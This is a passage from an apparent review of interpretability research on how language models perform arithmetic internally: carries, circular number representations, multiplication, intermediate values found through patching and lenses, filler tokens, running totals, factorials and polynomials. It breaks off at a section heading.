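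Other attempts to change a carry have mostly failed. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that carries become readable in Llama 3 8B from about layer 14 and are almost perfectly readable by layer 19, well before the digits of the answer. But Yan used only probes and did not try to change the carries. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also found readable carries in Olmo-3-7B and tried to change them in three ways. Pushing the state along the probes' directions did not control the carries reliably. A method that learns which directions to replace gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of 64 test cases, and replacing whole states with those from another problem never gave it.

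Dalton notes that nobody has yet found a circuit in which changing a digit also updates the carry correctly. These failures don't prove that the model ignores the carries Dalton could read, because it was writing out its working during the patching test and may have been able to recover the carry from the surrounding text. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) offers another explanation, that ordinary training data never force a model to learn systematic carrying. The paper does find an explicit carry in a small transformer trained on suitably spaced multiplication problems.

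Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Some of these models can reason before they reply, so the results don't all measure direct answers. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying mistakes in columns that totalled 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for a carry. These are the cases where the carry potential is within 0.1 of 1.

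Bie and colleagues found that the model seems to get each of these close carries wrong independently, with about the same probability. Adding two random 100-digit numbers involves about 19 of them, so a model that got 2 percent of close carries wrong would add only about 68 percent of such pairs correctly, even if it made no other mistakes.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left.

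### One method or many rules?

Kantamneni and Tegmark see addition on circles as a general algorithm that models learn from ordinary text, while Nikankin and colleagues see only a collection of narrow rules, which they call a bag of heuristics. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learn shortcuts that predict one digit of the answer from a few input digits, starting with the shortcuts that need the fewest digits.

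The first two accounts partly describe the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons most important to each operation in Llama 3 8B by the type or types of rule they follow. Neurons of one type respond to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, such as even numbers. If a neuron responds to even results, Feucht and colleagues would assign it to the circle of period 2. It can then be part of a method that works for any two numbers in a certain range, as can the neurons that Baeumel and colleagues grouped by digit position.

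The accounts imply different results on unfamiliar numbers. A general method should work on any numbers in its range, even if the problem was not in the training text, and on other kinds of addition. If the model uses a collection of separate rules, its accuracy should vary from problem to problem, because some problems would match several strong rules and others only weak ones. If it uses shortcuts based on a few input digits, it should get the output digits right where those inputs are enough to determine them and wrong elsewhere.

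The general method explains the results on small numbers well. Levy and Geva note that Llama 3 8B adds seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, although there are about 100 trillion such problems. The model therefore can't be recalling memorized answers, but it could still be using a good set of rules. The results on months are harder to explain with rules that apply only to particular problems, because the same 28 neurons add numbers, months, days and hours, and a sum from one task can be used in another.

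The evidence for separate rules comes mainly from switching neurons off. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, while accuracy on other problems fell less. But removing part of a general method could have the same effect if that part mattered more for some numbers than for others.

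The problems that the model got wrong matched more rules on average than the ones it got right, so the model was not short of rules for them. But those rules added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. This result fits a general method with noisy parts at least as well as it fits a bag of heuristics.

The general method works less well outside its usual range. Yan cites experiments in which models failed when researchers replaced digits with unfamiliar symbols or changed the order of the numbers. An abstract procedure for addition should handle both changes, though a model given new symbols may fail before it starts adding. The errors on 100-digit numbers are less clear evidence against a general method, because a correct procedure with a small chance of error at each close carry would still produce many such errors.

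Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that Clock may be only one of several methods the same model uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses two paths to add 36 and 59, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. For Llama 3.1 8B and sums up to about 100, the evidence fits a shared method made of many specialised neurons better than it fits unrelated rules. Nobody has shown that the same method extends to long numbers.

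The prediction about shortcuts held in multiplication. Deng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95 percent of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits of longer products fell to about 10 percent. Accuracy was U-shaped across the digits, whereas most people would expect it to drop steadily from right to left as carries build up.

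As further evidence for shortcuts, Deng and colleagues report that the models learned to output four times the correct product about as well as they learned to output the correct product. This evidence is less convincing, because a model that calculates products could also learn to multiply them by four.

### Why long multiplication is harder

The U shape follows from how the digits of a product depend on the digits of the two numbers. Consider 48 × 39 = 1,872. The last digit depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, so the model needs just two input digits to find it. The first digit depends mainly on the rough size of the two numbers. Any number in the forties times any number in the thirties lies between 1,200 and 1,911, so the first digit must be 1. The tens digit, 7, takes more computation because it depends on all four input digits. It is the last digit of 67, the sum of 4 × 9 = 36, 8 × 3 = 24 and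 the 7 carried from 72.

The middle digits of a product get harder to compute as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand produces nine columns, which contain, from right to left, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products of single digits. The fifth column uses every digit of both numbers, and its total includes a carry from the ten products to its right. The carry out of this column can be as large as 44, while a carry is never more than 1 when adding two numbers.

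Deng and colleagues measured how well each digit of a product can be predicted from only a few input digits. Like the models' accuracy, this predictability was U-shaped, higher for the first and last digits than for the middle ones. The researchers expect accuracy on the middle digits to improve with further training, as the models learn to use more of the input. But a rule that uses every relevant digit is hardly a shortcut, so at that point what they describe becomes hard to distinguish from calculation.

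Circles help less with multiplication than with addition. To multiply 8 by 6, a model would have to turn through the angle for 8 six times, instead of adding two angles once. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles and the line had 66 percent of the real state's effect when GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, compared with 86 percent for addition. Unlike in addition, the nine directions with the most variation did better than the circles and the line, at 85 percent, so the model seems to use some structure that the circles don't capture.

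The logarithmic line found by Yuchi and colleagues could help a model find the first digit of a product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. They didn't test whether models use the line this way. Even if models do, the line would give only the product's approximate size, and a table of one-digit products would give only its last digit, so the digits in between would still be undetermined.

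Addition and multiplication share some internal mechanisms. Yan trained a probe to read the hundreds digit of a sum, and at its best layer the probe also correctly read the hundreds digit of a product about 80 percent of the time. The model may therefore store sums and products in similar ways. But of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified as important for each operation, about 45 percent were important for that operation alone.

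Kimi K2.5's high score on four-digit multiplication shows that much larger models can get the middle digits right, so the U shape isn't a limit of transformers in general. The studies of small models don't explain how larger ones avoid it.

One explanation for transformers' difficulty with multiplication is that standard training doesn't encourage them to connect digits that are far apart. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reaches this conclusion by studying a model that did learn to multiply. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the way we write numbers, because a single line of text can put digits that need to be combined far apart. If the products of single digits are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply.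 However, that network repeats a local step many times, while a standard transformer has only a fixed number of layers to produce each token.

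## Do the intermediate values of a longer expression form inside the model?

Intermediate values form inside two of Anthropic's models for at least one expression. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly. They used the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to look for 21, 42 and 49 in the model's internal states at the equals sign.

### 21, then 42, then 49

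None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens readout through roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in the ranking together until about 71 percent of the network's depth, where 21 reached first place. The 42 reached first place about 8 percentage points deeper, and the 49 did so only in the last few layers.

The shared climb probably doesn't show that all three values were forming at once. Brauer and colleagues report that a J-lens built for DeepSeek V3 lifts all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of that network, so an early rise may only mean that the model expects to write a number.

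To test whether the answer depends on these values, Gurnee and colleagues changed them one at a time by adding differences between average states at a single layer. Changing the 21 flipped the answer at about 71 percent of the depth and had no effect much below or above that. Changing the 42 worked at about 79 percent, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each change worked at the depth where the J-lens ranked that number first. We would expect this pattern if the model calculated step by step, but not if it recalled the answer or used rough rules.

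This evidence is strong but narrow. The researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers, so the 21 and the 42 are only two measured layers apart. The patching also covers only one form of expression, which is an easy one for this model. Opus 4.5 gets fewer than half of Greenblatt's longer random expressions right when it must answer immediately, and this evidence doesn't show which of their intermediate values it forms.

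### One number in two places

Gurnee and colleagues also used J-lens swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to replace two intermediate values of the same expression with 63, one at a time. The model's top answer depended on which value they replaced. When they replaced the 21, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced the 42, it became 70, which is 63 + 7.

They chose what to swap using an attribution graph, a diagram in which each node is a concept found in the model's states and each link estimates how much one concept contributes to a later one. The node for 42 had links from the node for 21 and from a node for the word "doubled". The model seems to have merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation, doubling, before applying it. The link from "doubled" was fairly weak, but replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, the value of 21 × 3 + 7.

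The first addition was much less visible. In the graph, the 21 appears already computed, with some input from the position of the 17 and none from the 4. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens in a part of the model's state that the J-lens doesn't read. In the last addition, swapping the 7 made the answer that matched the new number much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely.

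The graph alone would be weak evidence. Most of the influence on the answer runs through parts of the model's state that the graph doesn't label. The researchers also chose which nodes to display, and they counted near misses such as 26 and 29 as part of the 21. The swaps are more convincing because each one changed the answer to a specific number that the researchers could calculate beforehand.

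### Why some number swaps fail

The failed swaps of 4 and 17 resemble the earlier failures with number words. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small whole numbers in a form that the J-lens misses or whether the J-lens vectors for them are inaccurate. Both explanations would predict what they found: swaps generally failed where the original concept was only faintly present in the readout, and number words were the faintest of the four kinds of concept they tried.

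All the numbers that resisted swapping were in the prompt, while the model had to work out the 21 and the 42. An experiment on counting characters fits this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 how long the lines in a short passage were, and it answered 46. When they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number instead, the same swap changed the answer from F (forty) to S (sixty). The two questions gave similar results on eleven passages. However, the experiments were not designed to compare given numbers with computed ones, so the pattern is only suggestive.

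The same passages also show how much calculation the J-lens can miss. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right column, which requires some measure of the line's length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap didn't move the line break. The J-lens may miss the addition of 4 and 17 in a similar way.

The failed swaps say little against the patching results in Opus 4.5, because the averages used there don't depend on the J-lens vectors.

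### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

A model can also work on arithmetic without ever writing the result. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. They used the J-lens to read the model's states at the token "ook" in "crookedly". From lower to higher layers, it showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the rest of the word.

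This result is weaker evidence of calculation than the patching. The model has probably seen many times that 3² is 9. The copied sentence also doesn't depend on the nine or the seven, so changing them could not reveal whether one leads to the other. The result does show that the text a model is writing can be a poor guide to what it is working on.

The result appeared nearly as often when the prompt merely mentioned the problem as when the model was instructed to concentrate on it. It appeared less often, but still sometimes, when the problem was described as irrelevant, and almost never when the prompt didn't contain the problem.

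A calculation seems to compete with whatever else the model is thinking about. When the model also had to think about citrus fruits, the fruits appeared at the token "ook" and the seven at the word "on". Across many such prompts, the computed answer was near the top of the readout somewhere in the sentence 95 percent of the time when the calculation was the only extra task, and 72 percent when there was another. Two topics that needed no calculation shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

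### Systems of equations

Brauer and colleagues found similar chains of values in DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, two open models whose states anyone can examine. The problems define one variable in terms of another and also include variables irrelevant to the question. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2bec − 21, and the model must calculate 2cad − 29. Solving it step by step gives 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

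Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. The two models' scores aren't comparable, because Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version in which every multiplier was 2, instead of 2 or 3, and the constants were smaller. The newer Kimi K2.5 normally reasons in words before it answers. With that reasoning switched off, filler raised its accuracy from 31 to 46 percent. When the prompt asked Kimi K2.5 to write the filler itself, as a count before its answer, accuracy rose from 29 to 46 percent on the attempts where it did so.

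Without filler, DeepSeek V3 has to compute the whole chain at the position where it answers. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 problems and averaged the readouts. The early values of the chain were readable in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, as with 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5.

With 25 dots between question and answer, the values kept this order by depth but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions rather than hiding a chain of thought in the dots. That would fit the theoretical result that filler adds width but not depth. But the comparison is based on looking at averaged heatmaps for one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the two methods are different algorithms.

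They also tried to recover the values without knowing what to look for. For each problem, they took the logit lens readouts from the upper half of the layers at every filler position, subtracted the average over all problems, and added up each token's scores. The table gives the percentage of problems DeepSeek V3 answered correctly in which each value was among the highest-ranked numbers.

| Value (number in the example) | In the top two | In the top ten |
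|---|---|---|
| Given number (50) | 2 | 51 |
| First product (100) | 11 | 64 |
| Middle variable (79) | 82 | 97 |
| Second product (158) | 61 | 93 |
| Answer (129) | 22 | 80 |

These rates are far above chance. The middle variable was in the top five for 95 percent of the problems, but it was in the top five of a different problem's readout only about 1 percent of the time. When the middle variable wasn't in first place, the second product from the same calculation was there two-thirds of the time. The number supplied in the prompt was the hardest to find, much as the 4 and the 17 left little trace in Sonnet 4.5.

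To test whether the answer depends on the filler, Brauer and colleagues formed 409 pairs of problems with the same final question but different middle variables. They copied the stored states at 100 dots from one problem, the donor, into the run on the other. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the possible next tokens. The model changed its answer in 35 percent of the pairs but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4 percent, so most of the changes came from disrupting the calculation.

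One reason may be that the model could still read the original question, which contradicted the transplanted states. The result shows that the answer depends on something in the dots, but not which value. The dots may also contain the donor's second product or its finished answer, and copying either would shift the model's answer in the same direction as copying the middle variable. The patching in Opus 4.5 is better evidence because it changed one value at a time and gave a different depth for each.

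In a simpler task, DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable at the dots, but the sum usually was not. The sum was among the top two numbers for 22 percent of the correct answers and 2 percent of the wrong ones. On most of the problems it got wrong, the model had recalled both atomic numbers but failed to add them.

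In this task, the researchers could also transplant one number at a time by using pairs of problems that had the other number in common. With the logit lens, they could read the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 raised the donor's answer almost as far as transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. The positions where the number is readable are therefore also the ones that influence the answer. A J-lens found the values at the same layers and positions.

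### Setting up a calculation and carrying it out

An intermediate result can be a choice of operation rather than a number, since a model solving a word problem must work out which operation to use before it can calculate. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated this step from the arithmetic in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In the ordinary version, the model must give the amount earned, 10. In the second, it only has to write the expression, 12 × (50/60). The third replaces the numbers with letters, so the answer is x × (y/60). In the last, the model gets the finished expression and only has to calculate its value.

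Without written steps, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters made fewer mistakes setting up an expression than calculating its value. Written steps helped mainly with calculating. For the four largest models, they raised accuracy by an average of 59 points on calculating the value of finished expressions, 18 points on setting up expressions with numbers, and 7 points on setting them up with letters. Sprague and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by giving models a formal plan to carry out.

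This comparison somewhat favors setting up a problem over computing the answer. An expression such as x × (y/60) takes several tokens, so the model has several forward passes to write it and can use what it has already written. A short number may take only one pass. The scores alone therefore don't show that a model can set up a problem and solve it within a single pass.

Cheng and colleagues examined the layers of Llama 3 8B as it worked on simple problems in which a word such as "buys" or "eats" determines whether to add or subtract. At the last position, the operation became readable in layers 13 and 14, the two numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also located addition at layer 18 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

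Patching between problems confirmed the order. The researchers copied states from a problem that called for 5 + 3 into one that called for 11 − 7:

- At layers 13 and 14, the copied state raised the probability of 18. That is 11 + 7, which is the answer to neither problem, so the state must have carried the addition but not the numbers.
- From layer 15, the 5 and the 3 came along too. The probability of 18 fell and that of 8 rose.
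- By layer 18, the model simply gave the other problem's answer, 8.

They then copied states from a problem with letters, whose solution was x − y, into a problem that called for 5 + 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 2. Since the first problem contained no numbers, the copied states could only have supplied the subtraction. This also worked when the two problems were worded differently, and when the operation was multiplication or division.

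Llama 3 8B therefore forms the operation separately and then applies it to whatever numbers it is given, as Sonnet 4.5 does with doubling. These examples need only one operation, though, so they don't show whether the model can use the result of one operation in another.

### Running totals

A small model can learn to pass results from one step to the next if its training data make this easy. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, followed by a request for c. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so every value fitted into one token. The chains had up to five steps, always listed in the order of calculation.

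The model solved every new problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step problems, although it was not trained on problems that long. Memorization can't explain these results, because the researchers removed test problems whose earlier steps matched those in the training data.

Three experiments indicate that the model keeps a running total. In the first, Lin and colleagues changed one number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting states into the original run. The states that mattered were mostly at the ends of the steps, and they were in higher layers for later steps.

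They also changed two numbers in a way that left a later total the same. If a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5 become a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, then a drops from 10 to 5 but d is still 15. The effect of patching was strong in the first two steps and then faded, as it should if the later steps use only the value of d.

Finally, they limited how far back attention could reach. Each step was six tokens long. When each token could attend to only six tokens, including itself, the model failed completely. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the end of the previous step. The model didn't need to attend to the whole chain, because the previous step already held the total.

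### When a variable is subtracted

The running total disappeared when Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on chains with their steps in shuffled order. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 percent, even when the test problems listed the steps in order. Most of the failures involved subtracting a variable, as in z = 11 − m. These are the scores, in percent, for test problems with the steps in order:

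| Variables subtracted | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| One | 83 | 33 | 20 |
| Two | 35 | 8 | 4 |

Guessing among 23 possible values would be right about 4 percent of the time, so the model did no better than chance on five-step problems with two subtracted variables.

Lin and colleagues think the model skips the intermediate values and adds up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. In their example, m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m and b = z + 22. Working these out in order gives m = 11, z = 0 and b = 22. Adding up the numbers as they appear gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. This is wrong because the minus sign in front of m should reverse the signs of 16 and −5, which would give 11 − 16 + 5 + 22 = 22.

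If the second line is z = m − 11 instead, the same method gives the correct answer, 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. The two versions contain the same symbols and need the same number of steps, so they should be about equally hard for a model that computes m first.

Stringing the numbers together works when no variable is subtracted. It also suits a transformer, which can collect all the numbers at once and add them in parallel without computing any intermediate value first. This would explain why the order of the steps made little difference to the model trained on shuffled chains.

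Large models of the time failed in the same way. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on three-step problems, told them to answer immediately, and excluded replies that contained working. Every intermediate value in the problems was between 0 and 22, so the models didn't have to compute remainders. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent when no variables were subtracted to about 30 percent when two were, whatever the order of the steps.

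GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. If it had worked through the steps one by one, the nine-step problems should have been harder. This result is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o keeping a running total, though the answers alone can't show exactly what it did instead.

The model trained on ordered chains had about the same accuracy on seven-step problems however many variables were subtracted. A 12-layer network can therefore implement the right method, but training on shuffled chains didn't produce it.

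### Do the newer results answer the objection?

The newer results partly address this. A model can't get 49 by combining the numbers in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 unless it has some way to handle the multiplication, and when the 21 is swapped for another value inside Sonnet 4.5, the model doubles that value instead. The equations that Brauer and colleagues used also involve multiplication. A model could still avoid the middle variable by multiplying out, since 2(2 × 50 − 21) − 29 equals 4 × 50 − 71. But then there would be no reason for the middle variable's value, 79, to be so easy to find in DeepSeek V3's states.

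Neither experiment tests the failure, because neither makes the model subtract a value it has just worked out. Brauer and colleagues' expressions subtract only constants, and the expression with 21 and 42 has no minus sign. A model could calculate in steps when multiplication requires it and still combine numbers without working out intermediate values when a problem looks like a plain sum.

Greenblatt's random expressions contain subtracted brackets. In the earlier example, the model must subtract −1,901, the value of a long bracket, from 133. GPT-4o got 15 percent of these expressions right and Opus 4.5 got 47 percent. A model that always ignored the minus sign in front of a bracket would be unlikely to score 47 percent, so newer models probably handle at least some of these cases. We can't tell from the overall scores whether subtracted brackets still cause a disproportionate share of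 the mistakes.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of the paper by Lin and colleagues. Models from 2024 relied on a shortcut for chains of additions and subtractions, but the patching in Opus 4.5 shows that implicit evaluation is not always a shortcut. The same patching method could test whether current models still use this one. For example, the value of 60 − (4 + 17) × 2 is 18. Changing the intermediate value 21 to 22 should lower the model's answer to 16 if it calculates in steps, but raise the answer if it does not account for the minus sign.

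## Do models evaluate factorials, polynomials and algebra with letters in this way?

Recall can explain more of a model's success with factorials than with polynomials or algebra. A factorial depends on one number, so a model can memorize all the common ones. The value of a cubic polynomial depends on five numbers, its four coefficients and x. In algebra with letters, the answer is an expression, and there are unlimited possible expressions.

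### Factorials

A model that answers 5,040 when asked for 7! gives only weak evidence that it computed the value, because the value appears in many textbooks. There seems to be no published study that tests language models on factorials without written steps, or that looks inside a model for partial products such as 24, 120 and 720. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses 401 problems that include powers, logarithms and trigonometry but no factorials.

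The powers in that collection are the closest substitute. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT got all 25 powers of small whole numbers right (with exponents from 2 to 4) and none of the 25 powers with decimals. There are only about 30 such whole-number powers, so recall would explain the pattern. But so would difficulty, since 7⁴ takes just three multiplications and 5.5507 to the power of 2.0434 is much harder to calculate. ChatGPT was also free to write out its steps.

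The octopus problem that Claude Opus 4.5 solved has a similar answer, since eight tentacles can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, but the problem had been published.

A first test could compare 7! with 3 × 4 × 6 × 7 × 10, which is also 5,040 but isn't a standard fact. A model that calculates should do about as well on such products as on factorials of the same size, and a large gap would point to recall. Researchers could also ask questions that a remembered factorial doesn't answer by itself, such as 7!/5! + 3 = 45 and 13! mod 17 = 3 (the remainder when 13! is divided by 17). A model could reach these answers in several ways:

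| Question | Route | Values on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 7!/5! + 3 | Recall both factorials and divide | 5,040, 120, 42 |
| 7!/5! + 3 | Cancel the common factors | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| 13! mod 17 | Recall 13! and divide | 6,227,020,800 |
| 13! mod 17 | Multiply step by step, keeping only remainders | 2, 6, 7, 1, 6, 8, 13, 15, 14, 1, 12 |
| 13! mod 17 | Start from 16!, which leaves 16 by Wilson's theorem, and undo the last three factors | 16, 11 |

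A right answer to the first question would show that the model did at least the final addition rather than only remembering, but not which route it took. Patching the 42 wouldn't show the route either, because both routes pass through it, and changing it to 56 should give 59 in both cases. Larger factorials are better for telling the routes apart. For example, 61!/59! is 61 × 60 = 3,660, but 61! has 84 digits, so a model that gets this right has almost certainly cancelled the common factors.

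One right answer to 13! mod 17 is weak evidence, because a guess among the sixteen possible remainders would be right one time in sixteen. A better test would use all 314 questions of this form with n from 5 to 20 and a prime between n and 100. Ten of them follow directly from Wilson's theorem, and text about the others is presumably rare. If a model gets most of them right, researchers could look for the running product inside it. Changing the remainder of 12! from 12 to 11 there should change the answer from 3 to 7 if the model multiplies in order, and should have no effect if it recalls 13! and divides by 17.

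Small models would probably do badly on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B can't reliably find remainders after dividing by 12. *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024) reports that transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime memorised their training examples for primes such as 83, but mostly scored 0 percent on new inputs. A modulus of 17 is easier in one respect, because a model could store the whole multiplication table, which has only 289 entries.

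Recall is the best explanation for how models evaluate small factorials, because it is enough to produce the answers. There is no evidence yet of how models answer questions such as 13! mod 17.

### Polynomials without written steps

The first large tests of polynomials predate the models that most people now call language models. For *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated dozens of types of school-level questions, with two million training examples for each. One type asked for the value of a polynomial, such as x²y² + 2xy at x = 2 and y = 3, which is 48. The networks read each question character by character and had to write the answer straight away. At most 2 percent of the test questions could have appeared in the training data, so memorised answers can't explain much of the scores.

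A transformer with 30 million parameters did best. It averaged 76 percent over all types of question, and 50 percent on harder versions with larger numbers or more steps than it had seen in training. It scored at least 90 percent on questions that only added and subtracted several numbers, or only multiplied and divided them. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent when a question mixed all four operations and brackets, although the answers were no larger. Saxton and colleagues list polynomial evaluation alongside these mixed expressions as a task that requires calculating intermediate values and that the model does poorly on.

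They concluded that the model had learned "relatively shallow tricks", and some of its mistakes support this. It could add six ones, but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. It answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing. It could add larger numbers than it saw in training, but failed completely when there were more numbers to add than in training.

Saxton and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, which updates one internal state repeatedly as it reads. Its accuracy rose as they added up to 16 blank steps between the question and the answer, an early example of extra computation without written steps. Each blank step works on the result of the last, so it adds depth, unlike filler tokens in a transformer.

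### The same polynomials with and without steps

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) compared how well Google models evaluated polynomials without writing out the steps and with a "scratchpad", an early form of chain of thought. The polynomials had degree at most 3, with coefficients and inputs from −10 to 10 and values from −1,000 to 1,000. On the scratchpad, the model wrote the value of each term and then the total. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the terms are −7, 7 and 5, and the total is 5.

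A model with 137 billion parameters saw four solved examples in its prompt, and a model with 8 billion trained on 10,000 polynomials. These are the percentages they got right on 2,000 new ones:

| | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 137 billion parameters, four examples | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, trained on the task | 31.8 | 50.7 |

Recall can't explain the trained model's direct score, because four coefficients and an input in this range can be combined in about four million ways, before removing those with values that are too large. But easy inputs may explain a good part of it. At x = 0 the answer is the constant term, and at x = 1 it is the sum of the coefficients. If Nye and colleagues drew the inputs evenly, at least one in seven was −1, 0 or 1. The limit on the values would raise that share, because it mostly removes polynomials with large inputs. A model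 that could solve only these cases would score above 8.8 percent but probably below 31.8.

The scratchpad doesn't remove all the hidden calculation either. To write the value of 2x³ at x = 4, the model must still get from 4 to 128 without writing 16 or 64. That may be one reason even the trained model was right only 50.7 percent of the time with its steps written out. With four terms and a total to write, it would need to get each line right about 87 percent of the time to reach that score.

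There seems to be no newer test of polynomials with direct answers, apart from work on repeated polynomial maps in models that feed vectors back to themselves instead of words. Current general models would very likely do much better than those of 2021. Evaluating 2x³ − 3x² + x − 5 at x = 4 takes seven operations if the powers are computed in parallel. Greenblatt's random expressions take about as many, and the strongest models of late 2025 got about half of them right. A polynomial may even be easier, because a model can retrieve 4³ = 64 from memory.

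There is also direct evidence for polynomials of degree one. Brauer and colleagues used equations containing 2bec − 21, for example, and the value of this expression was easy to read from DeepSeek V3's states.

### Which formula does the model follow?

Many polynomials can be evaluated in more than one way, and the intermediate values can show which way a model uses. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113, which equals (a + b)(a − b) modulo 113. For a = 10 and b = 3, both formulas give 91, but the intermediate values are 100 and −9 in the first and 13 and 7 in the second.

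Their method, circuit probing, looks for a small group of neurons whose combined output depends only on the value of interest, such as a². The researchers switch the group off to test whether the model needs that value. They found clear signs of a² and −b² in the attention part of the layer but none of a + b or a − b. Switching off the groups for a² and −b² confirmed that they mattered for the answer. Patching, and an experiment in which the researchers retrained the model on related tasks, also suggested that the model computes the answer as a² − b².

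This is good evidence that a transformer can evaluate a polynomial by computing intermediate values, though only in a tiny model trained on nothing else. Part of the calculation may still be recall, because there are only 113 possible inputs to square and the model can store every square in a table. Only the subtraction then has to combine the two numbers. The other formula would require the model to combine them twice and then multiply the results, which may be why it didn't learn that formula.

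A model may not use a power to compute its answer, even when researchers can read that power from its states. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives an example from a task that is roughly the reverse of evaluating a polynomial. A number written in base B is a polynomial in B, so 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the models had to find the coefficient of Bᴰ. The textbook method is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder modulo B. Three ten-layer transformers trained on this task averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on new combinations of N and B.

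Linear probes could read Bᴰ almost perfectly at the position of D, and the quotient nearly as well. They could read much of this even before training, when the weights were still random. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the position of D with the corresponding states from another problem. If the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, although the quotient was different. If it differed only in D, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So the answer positions took only D from that position, not the power or the quotient.

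The experiment doesn't show how the model combines N, B and D once they reach the answer positions, so the model could still compute a power there. But it means that finding 16 and 64 in a model's states as it evaluates a cubic at x = 4 would not be enough.

Patching could show how a model evaluates 2x³ − 3x² + x − 5, which equals 79 at x = 4. Suppose researchers replace the model's internal representation of the square, 16, with that of 25. If the model builds the cube from the square, its answer should become 124. If it recalls the cube separately, the answer should become 52. If it uses Horner's rule, it never forms the square, and the answer should stay at 79. Nobody appears to have tried this on a general model. For now, the most likely explanation for correct answers is that models calculate using some remembered powers, but this is an inference from results on a related task, evaluating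 nested expressions.

### Expanding and simplifying

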